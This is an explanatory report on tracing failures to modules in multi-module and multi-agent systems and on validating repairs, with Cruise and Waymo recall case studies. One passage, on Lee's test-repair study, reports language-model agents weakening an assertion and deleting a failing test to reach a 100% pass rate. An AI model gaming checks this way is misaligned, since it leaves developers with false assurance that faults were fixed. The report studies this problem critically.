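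Such a study would take a lot of computing time. Detecting a fall in the collision rate from 10% to 8% with reasonable confidence takes about 3,200 independent runs of each version. Schreier and colleagues needed three days on one graphics card to test a detector on 36 routes, whereas the detectors' own tests took about four minutes. At about two hours per route, 3,200 runs would take nearly nine months for each version. Running both versions in the same scenarios would reduce the number of runs needed, and using many machines would shorten the time.

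## Whether a failure can be traced to a module

Developers who repair one module assume that the fault is in that module. AutoRepair, for example, retrains a car's controller on the assumption that the controller caused the unsafe driving. In a system with several modules, developers first need fault attribution, which means finding the module, step or connection that caused a failure.

A natural method is to blame the first module along the data's path whose output looks wrong, but this can pick the wrong module because that error may be harmless. If a detector misses a stop sign but a tracker makes up for it, and the car then crashes for another reason, the detector's visible error did not cause the crash. Errors can also grow as they pass through the system. An error of one pixel in a stereo camera's output can shift a distant car's estimated position by several metres, so the output of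 the module where the error began looks almost right.

Starting from the end of the system can also mislead. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug in Baidu's Apollo software that kept a car behind a nearly stationary vehicle although it had room to overtake. The fault was in the prediction module, where a badly written filter discarded correct paths for nearby vehicles. This led to a false forecast that the other vehicle would get in the way. The planner looked overcautious, but its decision was reasonable given that forecast.

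Several modules can also cause an error together. Nushi and colleagues describe a caption that mentioned a blender when the picture contained none. The detector listed "blender" with a low score, the language model built an unlikely sentence around the word, and the last module chose that sentence despite the low score. A better output from any of the three modules might have prevented the mistake.

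### People standing in for a repaired module

Nushi and colleagues simulated the repair of a module by paying people online to correct its output. They then passed the corrected output to the next module and asked people to rate the final caption.

The captioning system has three modules in sequence:

- The visual detector lists words that fit the picture, with a score for each, from a vocabulary of 1,000 words.
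- The language model writes 500 likely sentences from those words, without access to the picture.
- The reranker compares the sentences with the picture and picks the best one.

People corrected the detector by adding and removing objects and activities. They corrected the language model by deleting sentences that were not fluent or made no sense, and the reranker by choosing from its ten best sentences. The table shows the share of 1,000 pictures that received a satisfactory caption, meaning one that most raters gave at least 4 out of 5.

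| Simulated repair | Satisfactory captions | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% | +11.3 |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% | −0.7 |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% | +10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | +1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | +15.8 |
| All three modules | 86.9% | +29.1 |

The reranker mattered most, although the system's designers had expected the detector to. This is useful to know before spending months on a new detector, and the full set of corrections and ratings cost only $1,850.

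Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse. The drop of seven pictures in 1,000 could be chance, but Nushi and colleagues found a plausible reason for it. The language model often failed to form a sensible sentence from the right activity, and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office". The researchers conclude that a better detector needs a better language model, but they report no test of the two repairs together, which would have checked this directly.

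The gains from the three separate repairs add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from making them all together. The modules may still interact substantially, because two opposite effects could be cancelling out. Some pictures may need two repairs at once, so neither repair helps alone. Others may improve after either of two repairs, so the sum counts them twice.

The figure for the language model is probably too low, because people could delete its bad sentences but could not write new ones. In one picture, the detector had correctly listed "horse", but the model had produced no sentence that described the unusual scene, so deleting sentences could not help.

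Some faults lie in the connection between modules. One picture showed a guitar, but the system's vocabulary lacked that word, so the caption stayed unsatisfactory even after all the repairs. The method also requires outputs that people can read, so it would not work on the first module of a speech recogniser, which produces only a numerical description of the sound.

### Metamorphic relations and SETA

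Chowdhury and D'Souza designed SETA to work without human corrections. A module in the middle of a system usually has no labelled answers to test against, so SETA uses metamorphic relations, which are properties that should still hold after a harmless change to the input. For example, adding light fog to a photograph should not make a detector report new objects.

SETA runs the system on an original image and on a disturbed copy. For each run, it records an execution trace, which lists the modules that ran, their inputs and outputs, and the modules that received those outputs. It then compares the two traces and checks each module's relations. Over many tests, it calculates a failure contribution FC for each module i, and divides by the total for all m modules to get a share α:

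FCᵢ = (failing tests in which module i broke a relation) / (all failing tests)

αᵢ = FCᵢ / (FC₁ + … + FCₘ)

Suppose a detector passes parts of a picture to a classifier. In 100 tests, only the detector breaks a relation in 20, only the classifier does in 10, and both do in another 20, so 50 tests fail. The detector's failure contribution is 40/50 = 0.8 and the classifier's is 30/50 = 0.6. Dividing each by their sum, 1.4, gives shares of 0.57 for the detector and 0.43 for the classifier.

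These shares do not show what a repair would achieve, because the same scores can arise in two different situations. If the classifier went wrong in the 20 shared cases only because the detector gave it the wrong part of the picture, repairing the detector would leave 10 failing tests. If the classifier would have gone wrong anyway, repairing the detector would leave 30.

The definition of failure causes a further problem. SETA counts a system failure whenever any module breaks a relation, even if the final output is unchanged. Every broken relation therefore occurs in a failing test, and α in the formula is the module's share of all broken relations, here 40 out of 70. It does not measure whether the system did its job. Chowdhury and D'Souza describe the scores as correlations, not proof of a cause.

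SETA was applied to a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. A detector finds objects near the track, and some of these go to specialised classifiers, such as one that reads speed limits. When an image is disturbed, the detector's relations require that no new objects appear, that the remaining boxes overlap the original ones by more than 90%, and that their labels stay the same. A classifier only has to give the same label. The table shows the scores for five of the ten corruptions reported.

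| Corruption | Detector | Speed-sign classifier | Main-signal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Motion blur | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Snow | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Impulse noise | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.013 |

Chowdhury and D'Souza present these numbers as shares, which should add up to 1 for each corruption. They add up to 1.05 for brightness and only about 0.10 for impulse noise, so they must measure something else. It is safest to read them as a rough ranking.

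The detector has the highest score for all ten corruptions, but it may not be the weakest module, because it has more relations to break and the overlap rule is strict. The relations are also too lenient in one respect. A detector that finds nothing in fog passes, because it reports no new objects and has no boxes to compare.

In a simpler check, Chowdhury and D'Souza used SETA to estimate the accuracy of three image classifiers that vote on an answer. The estimates were within two percentage points of the true values. SETA ranked a custom-built network last, estimating its accuracy at 81.33% and that of another network, VGG16, at 81.74%. VGG16 was actually last, with a true accuracy of 79.84% compared with 80.00% for the custom-built network. This shows that SETA can't separate modules that perform about equally well.

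### From a failed drive to the faulty code

HINT, the method that Zheng and colleagues developed for driving systems, tries to separate causes from side effects. It works on the recording of a single failed drive:

1. Line up the outputs of all modules in time, and use temporal logic to find when the car broke its requirement.
2. Reconstruct the scene from above, and have a language model describe it.
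3. List the modules that could be responsible. For each suspect, check whether its inputs explain its output, whether the output fits what the later modules did, and whether it makes sense on the map.
4. Decide whether each oddity is a source fault, an effect passed on from another module, an attempt to compensate for another module, or a coincidence.
5. Within the chosen module, compare what the design documents require with what the code does, and rank the functions by how badly the two disagree.

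Zheng and colleagues tested HINT on 72 faulty versions of Apollo, 63 with faults they had inserted and nine with real bugs from Apollo's history. HINT named the right module for eight of the nine real bugs. For seven, it also ranked the right class, a unit of code that groups related functions, among its top five candidates. Claude Code, a general programming agent from Anthropic, did so for five. On the inserted faults, HINT succeeded in 42 of 63 cases and Claude Code in 18.

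The evidence for the true cause of each failure is strong. In every case, the correct version of Apollo passed the test and the version with one changed piece of code failed it, so undoing that change removes the failure. But this also means every failure had a single cause. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that HINT assumes one dominant faulty module, and they included only failures that appeared within five seconds of the faulty behaviour.

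All the faults were in the code of the control, planning and prediction modules, and none were in perception. The inserted faults were programming mistakes such as reversed conditions and wrong thresholds. HINT's results therefore provide little evidence about failures caused by a network's weights, where there is no design document to compare with each layer.

### Finding the guilty agent in a log

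Systems built from several language-model agents are easier to inspect in one respect because the agents exchange messages in ordinary language. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could find the cause of a failure by reading those messages. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems.

The paper defines a mistake as decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, and counts the earliest decisive mistake as the true cause. Three experts identified these mistakes by reading the logs, without rerunning the systems. The work took 84 hours, and the experts were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

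The table shows how often GPT-4o agreed with the experts. The figures are averages over automatically generated and hand-built systems, with and without the correct answer to the original task.

| How the model read the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choosing the faulty half | 40.5% | 13.6% |

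The best method for finding the step did little better than guessing. Two models designed for longer reasoning, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, were not consistently better. In aggregate, though, all three ways of reading the log correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the cause of the most failures on the hand-built system. A developer who only needs to decide which agent to work on could use this result, even though the individual diagnoses are often wrong.

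Newer methods collect evidence before using a model to judge the cause of a failure. FlowFixer, the workflow-repair tool from *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*, uses formal conditions to do this. Its attribution accuracy was between 4.8% and 33.1% higher than competing methods'. It favors early nodes as the likely source of a failure, which is a reasonable rule of thumb but can mislead when an early mistake does no harm.

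*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) also checks each step against rules. In one example, a shopping agent reported that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx recounted them from the shop's data, found a different number and recorded the contradiction as evidence. A language model then used such evidence to choose the step that caused the failure. Barke and colleagues report that this identified the step 75% better on average than earlier work. That gain is relative, so AgentRx could still choose the wrong step in a large share of cases.

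Their benchmark has 170 failed runs and defines the true cause differently, as the first failure from which the system does not recover. The difference matters because long runs contain many mistakes. Annotators found 295 failures in 44 runs of Magentic-One, a general-purpose multi-agent system, or nearly seven per run.

All 44 runs come from Who&When. Barke and colleagues describe one in which the two benchmarks mark different steps as the cause of the failure. Who&When marks a mistake that the agent in charge had recovered from by handing the work to another agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when the system invented a file path. Who&When's formal definition makes such disagreements likely, because it assumes that the steps after a corrected mistake are also adjusted to be correct. Correcting an early mistake can therefore seem to save the run even if the real agent would still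 have made the later one.

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) comes closer to the AgentRx definition. It looks for the action that puts the system in a state where failure is inevitable. Whether failure is inevitable depends on what the agents can still do, which a reader of the log can only estimate.

### Changing a step and running it again

The more direct test is counterfactual replay, in which the developer restores the system to an earlier step, changes what happened there and lets the run continue. If the run now succeeds, the change is arguably a repair.

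*CausalFlow* (2026) uses this test to look for single-step edits that make a failed run succeed, and keeps the smallest. *Dittany* (2026) describes an earlier method, DoVer, that tests competing explanations of a failure in a similar way. *STAR* (2026), which concerns agents that diagnose faults in online services, argues that looking for one faulty step is unreliable and expensive. It instead looks for the faulty stage of the work, corrects it and replays what follows.

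Replay has its own difficulty, because the result depends on the agent that finishes the run. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, define the gain from a repair as the difference between two probabilities of success:

Rₑ(r) = pₑ(h, a′) − pₑ(h, a)

Here h is the history up to the changed step, a is the original action, a′ is the replacement, and e is the agent that continues. The second term removes successes due to luck on the rerun, as Dubey's resampling test did.

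Liao and Liang studied 60 failures of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, in a text game about household tasks. They tried about six alternative actions at each of three points in a run and used replays to choose the best one. Repairs chosen using replays by the larger Qwen2.5-14B raised the small model's chance of success by 25 percentage points less than repairs chosen using the small model's own replays. In one run, the small model's best repair at the first step was going to the fridge. The larger model already succeeded from that step without a repair, so for that model the first step was not a mistake.

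The cause of a failure therefore depends on more than the log. In a harder test of reading logs without replay, a language model received the log, the list of possible repairs and the name of the agent that would carry them out. In the household game, the repairs it chose were worth 53 points less than those chosen with the agent's own replays, partly because the log did not show what was inside closed containers.

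Liao and Liang also tested single-step replay on a small grid with a key, a door and a trap, and found that many failures had no useful single-step repair.

### Repairs that work only together

A failure that can't be fixed by repairing any single module may still be fixed by repairing more than one. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second when a pedestrian steps into the road. Its planner brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so the car needs 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop. With a repaired planner, it would brake at 7.5 metres per second squared and need 15 metres. A repaired detector would detect the pedestrian sooner. The distances in the table are invented and ignore reaction time.

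| Repair | Needs to stop | Detects at, clear weather | Result | Detects at, fog | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 m | 20 m | Hits | 12 m | Hits |
| Detector | 22.5 m | 30 m | Stops | 20 m | Hits |
| Planner | 15 m | 20 m | Stops | 12 m | Hits |
| Both | 15 m | 30 m | Stops | 20 m | Stops |

In clear weather, repairing either module is enough to fix the failure, so it makes little sense to attribute the failure to one of them. In fog, neither repair is enough alone, so a developer who tests one repair at a time would wrongly conclude that neither module matters.

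Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, define this distinction formally. They search for every set of changes that makes the run succeed when no smaller part of the set would, and call the collection of these sets the minimal repair family. If u and v are two messages between agents, the family {{u}, {v}} means that correcting either is enough, and {{u, v}} means that both must be corrected. Ranking messages by blame can't capture this difference.

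The method tests messages singly and in pairs. It first discards messages that could not have influenced the failure, then replaces each remaining message with a correct version and replays the run. If correcting one message is enough to prevent the failure, the method skips every pair that contains it. It tests other pairs only if the two messages come from different agents, neither influences the other, and both feed into a later step.

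Li and colleagues tested the method on 90 simulated workflows, divided equally among failures with one cause, failures with alternative repairs and failures that needed a joint repair. The method found the complete repair family in all 90, using an average of 25.3 replays, compared with 56.3 for trying every message and every pair of messages. It was also right in all 24 further cases with real language-model agents. Testing one message at a time failed in every joint case, necessarily, because no single change can repair those failures. A language model that only read the log also got every joint case wrong.

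The method achieved these perfect scores under favourable conditions. The researchers had corrupted the messages and kept the correct versions, so the method did not have to write a repair. It also needs an accurate map of which messages influence which others. When the researchers hid 10% of the connections, the share of repair families it recovered fell from 100% to 55.2%.

The restriction on pairs is more serious for systems whose modules work in sequence. The method excludes joint repairs when one message influences the other, and it found a repair for none of the 30 simulated workflows of this kind. A detector's output influences a planner's, so the method would miss the joint repair in the foggy example.

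### When there is a single culprit

A failure comes from a single module if repairing that module removes the failure and repairing any other module alone does not. This is most likely when a working system breaks after a single change, as in the Apollo tests. Developers can then undo the change and see whether the failure disappears.

A failure is less likely to be traceable to one module in a system that has never handled a situation correctly and whose modules are all partly wrong, as in the captioning system. Several repairs may then work equally well, so developers have to choose between them by cost and side effects. In clear weather, a planner that brakes harder would save the pedestrian but would also make every other stop rougher. A better detector would instead help any other module that uses its output.

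Repairing a system that is still running may not require finding the module that caused the failure. *Dittany* compares the results a task requires with those the agents have already produced and those the remaining agents can still supply. If planned work can supply a missing result, Dittany schedules or waits for that work. It changes the workflow only if a prerequisite is missing or the planned work is unsuitable.

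We don't know how often real failures need joint repairs. Li and colleagues chose the proportions in their benchmark, and the totals from the captioning experiment could reflect many joint cases or very few. Developers can measure this for their own system by simulating repairs to each module, and then to each pair of modules, on the same failing runs. This is practical because systems usually have few modules. Four modules require four single repairs and six paired repairs, whereas a log of 100 steps would require 100 single changes and 4,950 pairs.

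## What counts as a repair, and whether repairs last

After developers change a system's modules, they need evidence that the change worked. Often they only check that the system now succeeds on a run that failed before. This is weak evidence, because the system may have succeeded by luck, and the change may have broken something that nobody tested.

### Four things to show

Suppose an agent books train tickets and sometimes books the return journey for the wrong day. Its developers rewrite a prompt and want to call the agent repaired. They need to show four things:

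1. The failure is gone. The agent now handles the requests that went wrong.
2. It is gone in similar cases, such as requests with other dates, cities and wording that the developers didn't use while writing the prompt.
3. Nothing else broke. The agent still handles the requests that it got right before.
4. The result isn't luck. The agent's output varies from run to run, so a single success proves little.

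Few studies of system repair show all four. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, for example, used the same few tests both to find and to judge new integration rules for a car. Lyu and colleagues tested their repaired controllers on 1,000 new runs and found that some repairs had made the system less safe.

Showing that a repair broke nothing else takes many test cases. If a repair breaks a share q of the cases that used to work, the chance of seeing no regressions in m of those cases, chosen at random, is (1 − q)ᵐ. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/m. Developers who recheck 300 cases and find no regressions can therefore be fairly confident only that the true share is below 1%. An agent that makes 10,000 bookings a day could still make up to 100 new mistakes each day.

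### How many reruns rule out luck

Suppose the agent succeeds in 50% of runs before the repair and seems to succeed in 70% afterwards. The table shows how often a gain of at least 20 percentage points would appear by chance if the repair had no effect.

| Runs of each version | Chance that a useless repair looks this good |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25% |
| 20 | 13% |
| 50 | 3% |
| 90 | 0.5% |

With ten runs of each version, five successes against seven is therefore hardly evidence at all. Fifty runs may look like enough, but a repair that really adds 20 points will show a smaller gain in about half of all experiments. Developers need enough runs to recognise a real improvement even when it looks smaller than it is. The standard formula for the number of runs of each version is:

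n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after the repair. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. With rates of 0.5 and 0.7:

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.04 ≈ 90

The developers need about 90 runs of each version. Detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% would take about 384 runs of each. The runs should also cover many different requests, because 90 reruns of one booking show only that the agent can now make that booking.

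Repair tools often use far fewer runs. Liao and Liang describe a published rule that accepts a repair if two of three replays succeed. If the agent would succeed half the time anyway, this rule accepts 50% of useless repairs and only 78% of repairs that raise the success rate to 70%. Dubey's control, which reran failures without advice, guards against accepting useless repairs.

The more repairs developers try, the more likely it is that at least one will appear to work by chance. If they test ten useless prompts with ten runs each, there is an 85% chance that at least one prompt succeeds seven times or more. They can use these runs to choose the best prompt, but they need new runs to measure how good it is.

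### Who decides that a run went well

All these calculations depend on a way to tell success from failure, which software testers call an oracle. For an image classifier, the oracle is a set of labelled pictures. A whole system rarely has anything so simple. Labels for its modules aren't enough, because they can show that the detector missed a stop sign in one frame but not whether the car behaved acceptably.

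Written requirements come closer to what people want, but they cover only part of it. One of the temporal-logic requirements that Lyu and colleagues used for cruise control sets a minimum gap and a maximum speed. A car that stays parked while the traffic ahead drives away meets this requirement. Engineers could add a minimum speed, but a car could still meet the requirement while braking and accelerating sharply enough to make passengers sick. Even after engineers add a condition that rules out one bad solution, a search program may find another.

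*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* documents what can happen when a repair tool has only a pass-or-fail signal. Lee (2026) studied a group of language-model agents that write tests for a large business web application, run them in a browser and repair the tests that fail. Sometimes the test is at fault, for example because a designer has renamed a button, so the tool must be able to change tests. This means it can also change them for the wrong reason.

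In one case, a test required a value to equal 5. After several failed repairs, the tool replaced this with a check that accepts any value except zero or an empty value. The test then passed, but it would also have passed if the application had produced 4 or 500. In another case, the tool repeatedly failed to repair one of two tests and finally deleted it, and the report on that run showed a pass rate of 100%.

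Lee examined 300 consecutive reports from 126 days, covering ten groups of related tests. Seven groups eventually passed, a success rate of 70%. In two of those seven, the tool had weakened or deleted a test, and counting them as failures lowers the rate to 50%. These percentages are rough, because Lee classified the results alone and two of the three unsuccessful groups had no recorded repair attempts. The two bad repairs are still clear evidence that a tool can reach a perfect score by changing the tests instead of fixing the fault.

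Lee recommends that a person approve any repair that weakens a check or reduces the number of tests. A program can easily detect a missing test, and often a weaker check too. But requiring approval protects only what the tests already cover. Lee also argues that better models alone can't remove the problem, because the agents don't know what each test was meant to protect. One case study can't establish that. A more capable model might infer a test's purpose from the product's documentation, if someone had written it down.

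### Repairs chosen with the wrong model

A repair can also pass a fair test and then work less well in deployment because the test used a different model or different settings. Developers often test repairs with a stronger model, or turn off the deployed model's randomness to make results repeatable. Liao and Liang, who found that a larger model chose worse repairs for a smaller one in a household game, also measured the harm from such substitutions more widely.

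Besides the household game and the small grid, the researchers used a simulated online shop and a customer-service test. The agents to be repaired ran on three small language models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-2B (the number before "B" is the size in billions of weights). For the main tests in the household game and the shop, the researchers took each agent's first 60 failures, without checking whether they were easy to repair, and let the agent finish the task ten times from each alternative action.

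Five of the ten runs were used to choose the best repair and the other five to score it, with scores averaged over 50 random splits. This prevents a repair from getting credit for the lucky runs that led to its selection. A substitute model also chose from the same actions, using five of its own runs for each action. Its choice was then scored on the deployed agent's runs.

In the table, the loss is how much less the deployed agent gained from the substitute's choice than from a choice based on the agent's own runs. The next column shows how much better the choice based on the agent's own runs was than a random one. Both are in percentage points of success, except in the shop, where they are in hundredths of the maximum reward.

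| Setting | Deployed agent | Substitute | Loss | Gain over a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household game | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | 25.5 | 70.7 |
| Household game | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | 7.4 | 70.7 |
| Household game | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 9.8 | 73.7 |
| Online shop | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | 7.3 | 16.3 |
| Online shop | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | 8.1 | 16.3 |
| Online shop | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 16.6 | 31.4 |
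| Customer service | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2.6 | 9.9 |

The losses in the shop are about half of what a good choice could gain there, even though they look small. The customer-service result is inconclusive by the standard Liao and Liang set in advance, because choosing well made too little difference there.

Using the deployed agent with its randomness switched off lowered scores by 8 to 13 points in the household game and by 6 to 13 in the shop. One reason is that an agent without randomness tends to repeat its mistakes, so it may fail after a repair that would usually have worked.

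Running the wrong model more times improved the repairs only slowly. In the household game, 20 runs of Qwen 14B for each alternative led to repairs about as good as those from a single run of Qwen 7B, and took more than 30 times as long on the same hardware. The two models also benefited from different repairs. Liao and Liang reran both repairs on 37 failures where the models' best repairs had differed. Qwen 7B did 33 points better with its own repair than with the larger model's, and Qwen 14B did 18 points better with its own than with the smaller model's. Because these failures were selected for disagreement, the result shows that real conflicts exist but not how common they are.

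### The same agent after training

A newer version of the same agent was an even worse substitute. Liao and Liang trained Qwen 7B on repairs that it had tested itself, producing four slightly different successors. The original agent succeeded 12% of the time when it continued from the chosen points without a repair, and the successors succeeded between 21% and 46% of the time. But when the successors chose repairs for the original agent, the loss was between 55 and 60 points. Most repairs made little difference to the successors, so their runs did little to show which repairs the original agent needed.

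Old repairs also went out of date: the original agent's successors no longer needed a repair at 73% to 82% of the points where the original had needed one. A company that rents a language model may face the same problem when the provider updates it, because a workaround for the old version may be unnecessary in the new one. Liao and Liang advise developers to check whether an old repair is still needed before reusing it.

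Their main recommendation is to test repairs with the agent that will use them, and to record which version that was. This can take few runs. In the household game, choosing with three runs of Qwen 7B for each alternative lost only 2 points compared with five runs. Testing with a substitute model is safer when one action is clearly best for every model. When the point of intervention was already set, Qwen 14B and Llama picked the same action as Qwen 7B in 86% to 90% of cases there. Their mistakes were mostly about where to intervene.

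Liao and Liang tested only small models, and each repair changed one action in one run. They didn't test changes to an agent's prompt or code, which last longer. It is reasonable to expect the same problem with those changes, since they also take effect through the agent's later actions, but its size is unknown.

### Cruise's recall in 2023

Makers of self-driving cars test most repairs in simulation and then watch what happens on the road. Some of this information becomes public in the United States because companies must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

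Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) concerns a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but also hit her. The software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. After such an impact, the car should usually leave the traffic lane, so it tried to pull over and dragged her forward.

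Cruise updated the subsystem that detects collisions and chooses the response. The company reports that a car with the new software would have stayed still on 2 October, which addresses the original failure. It also spent about three weeks reviewing driving data and simulating comparable situations, but it says this was to find out whether the old software could fail again. The report contains no results for the new software in similar cases. It also gives no figures on regressions, although a car that stays still too often could leave its passengers in moving traffic.

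Cruise could hardly have shown through driving alone that the repair worked. It estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. As with regressions, a company needs to drive about three times that distance, or 30 million to 300 million miles, without a recurrence to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen. Waymo, a larger competitor, was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA. Even at that pace, the test would take between 15 weeks and nearly three years.

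Cruise had already taken its 950 driverless cars off the road on 26 October 2023. It installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless cars before using them again. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), about a later recall, dates the restart of supervised operations to 14 May 2024. Months without a recurrence while the cars were parked are no evidence of whether the repair worked.

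### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's recall offers better evidence because its cars stayed in service. In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, traces this to two parts of the software. An older feature moved the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. It caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the way.

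This is a feature interaction, and a change in one module exposed it. Waymo doesn't report whether the new predictions were more accurate than the old ones. If they were, this is also a case of a better module making a system worse.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. Waymo says the repair changed the cars' priorities, so that they no longer put clearing the way above waiting for the bus. The update also contained other improvements for school buses. Waymo installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation". The report doesn't explain what the validation involved, how many situations it covered or whether Waymo looked for regressions.

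The choice of oracle matters here too. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault but states that no collisions occurred, so a test that counted only collisions, and not traffic violations, would have found nothing to repair.

### Violations after the update

The violations continued after Waymo had finished installing the update. The school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on all its buses, had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars between the start of the school year and mid-January 2026. The latest four, all after the update, were on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026).

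The district had also helped Waymo investigate. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's transport director describes a four-hour session in early December with two Waymo cars and seven buses, and says two or three more violations followed. Short tests easily miss rare failures. If a car wrongly passes one bus in 2,000, it has a 90% chance of making no mistakes in 200 staged encounters.

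The violation on 12 January differed from the pattern in the recall report. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and queried a remote human assistant about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

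Waymo's repair may have worked as intended in this case. It addressed a conflict between two priorities, and here the car was waiting until a person gave it false information. But the requirement to wait for the bus applies to the whole system, including the remote assistant, so by that standard the same failure had happened again. A company that defines a failure by its cause can report a successful repair while the public sees its cars break the same law.

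The August release also may not have caused all the earlier violations. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If some of those happened before the release, reversing its effects could not have been enough.

### Whether the rate fell

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the repair was adequate. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency found that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

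Both statements can be true, and neither shows whether the November 2025 update worked. Most incidents could have come after the update even if it greatly reduced their rate, because the later period is much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the 13 school weeks before the update and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it. The weekly rate would have fallen from about 1.5 to 0.9. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an unsigned blog post, reports that NHTSA's document marks the actual total count as confidential.

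Austin's figures allow a rough estimate of the update's effect in its first two months. At least four of the 24 violations came after the update, so at most 20 came before it. Excluding holidays, the rate was at most about 1.5 a week over the 13 or so school weeks before the update, and at least 0.8 a week over the five or so after it. The update therefore at best roughly halved the rate. Four violations are too few for a firm conclusion, and the number of Waymo cars near Austin's buses may also have changed.

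A better measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying there are "thousands" of school-bus encounters a week across the country, which is too vague for this calculation. But it does show that Waymo's fleet meets far more school buses than any one driver, so it could drive better than most people and still collect more citations. This undermines a popular comparison with people who received a citation in the first semester, about 98% of whom did not receive a second one, according to an Austin police official.

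Waymo's claim that it has received no citations since March is the best sign of a lasting repair, if the claim is complete. But the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation is cited only if a camera or a witness catches it. Waymo also says it made several improvements, so even if the violations have stopped, it is unclear which change stopped them.

### Repairs to one conflict at a time

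Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, describes a similar problem on freeways, where the company's cars could enter construction zones and drive through them at speed. It says the cars may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the second case, as with the school buses, a sensible aim could override a more important one.

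In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that Waymo then filed another recall because its cars could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving. Public accounts don't establish whether this is the July fault, the result of an incomplete repair of it, or a new fault. If the cause is again a conflict between two priorities, resolving one such conflict does little to prevent others.

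Waymo had no finished remedy for the closed lanes when it announced that recall, and it stopped driving on freeways nationwide. Cruise had similarly parked its driverless fleet. Stopping a service prevents the failure while the service is off, but it also ends the trips that the system handled correctly, which a repair should preserve.
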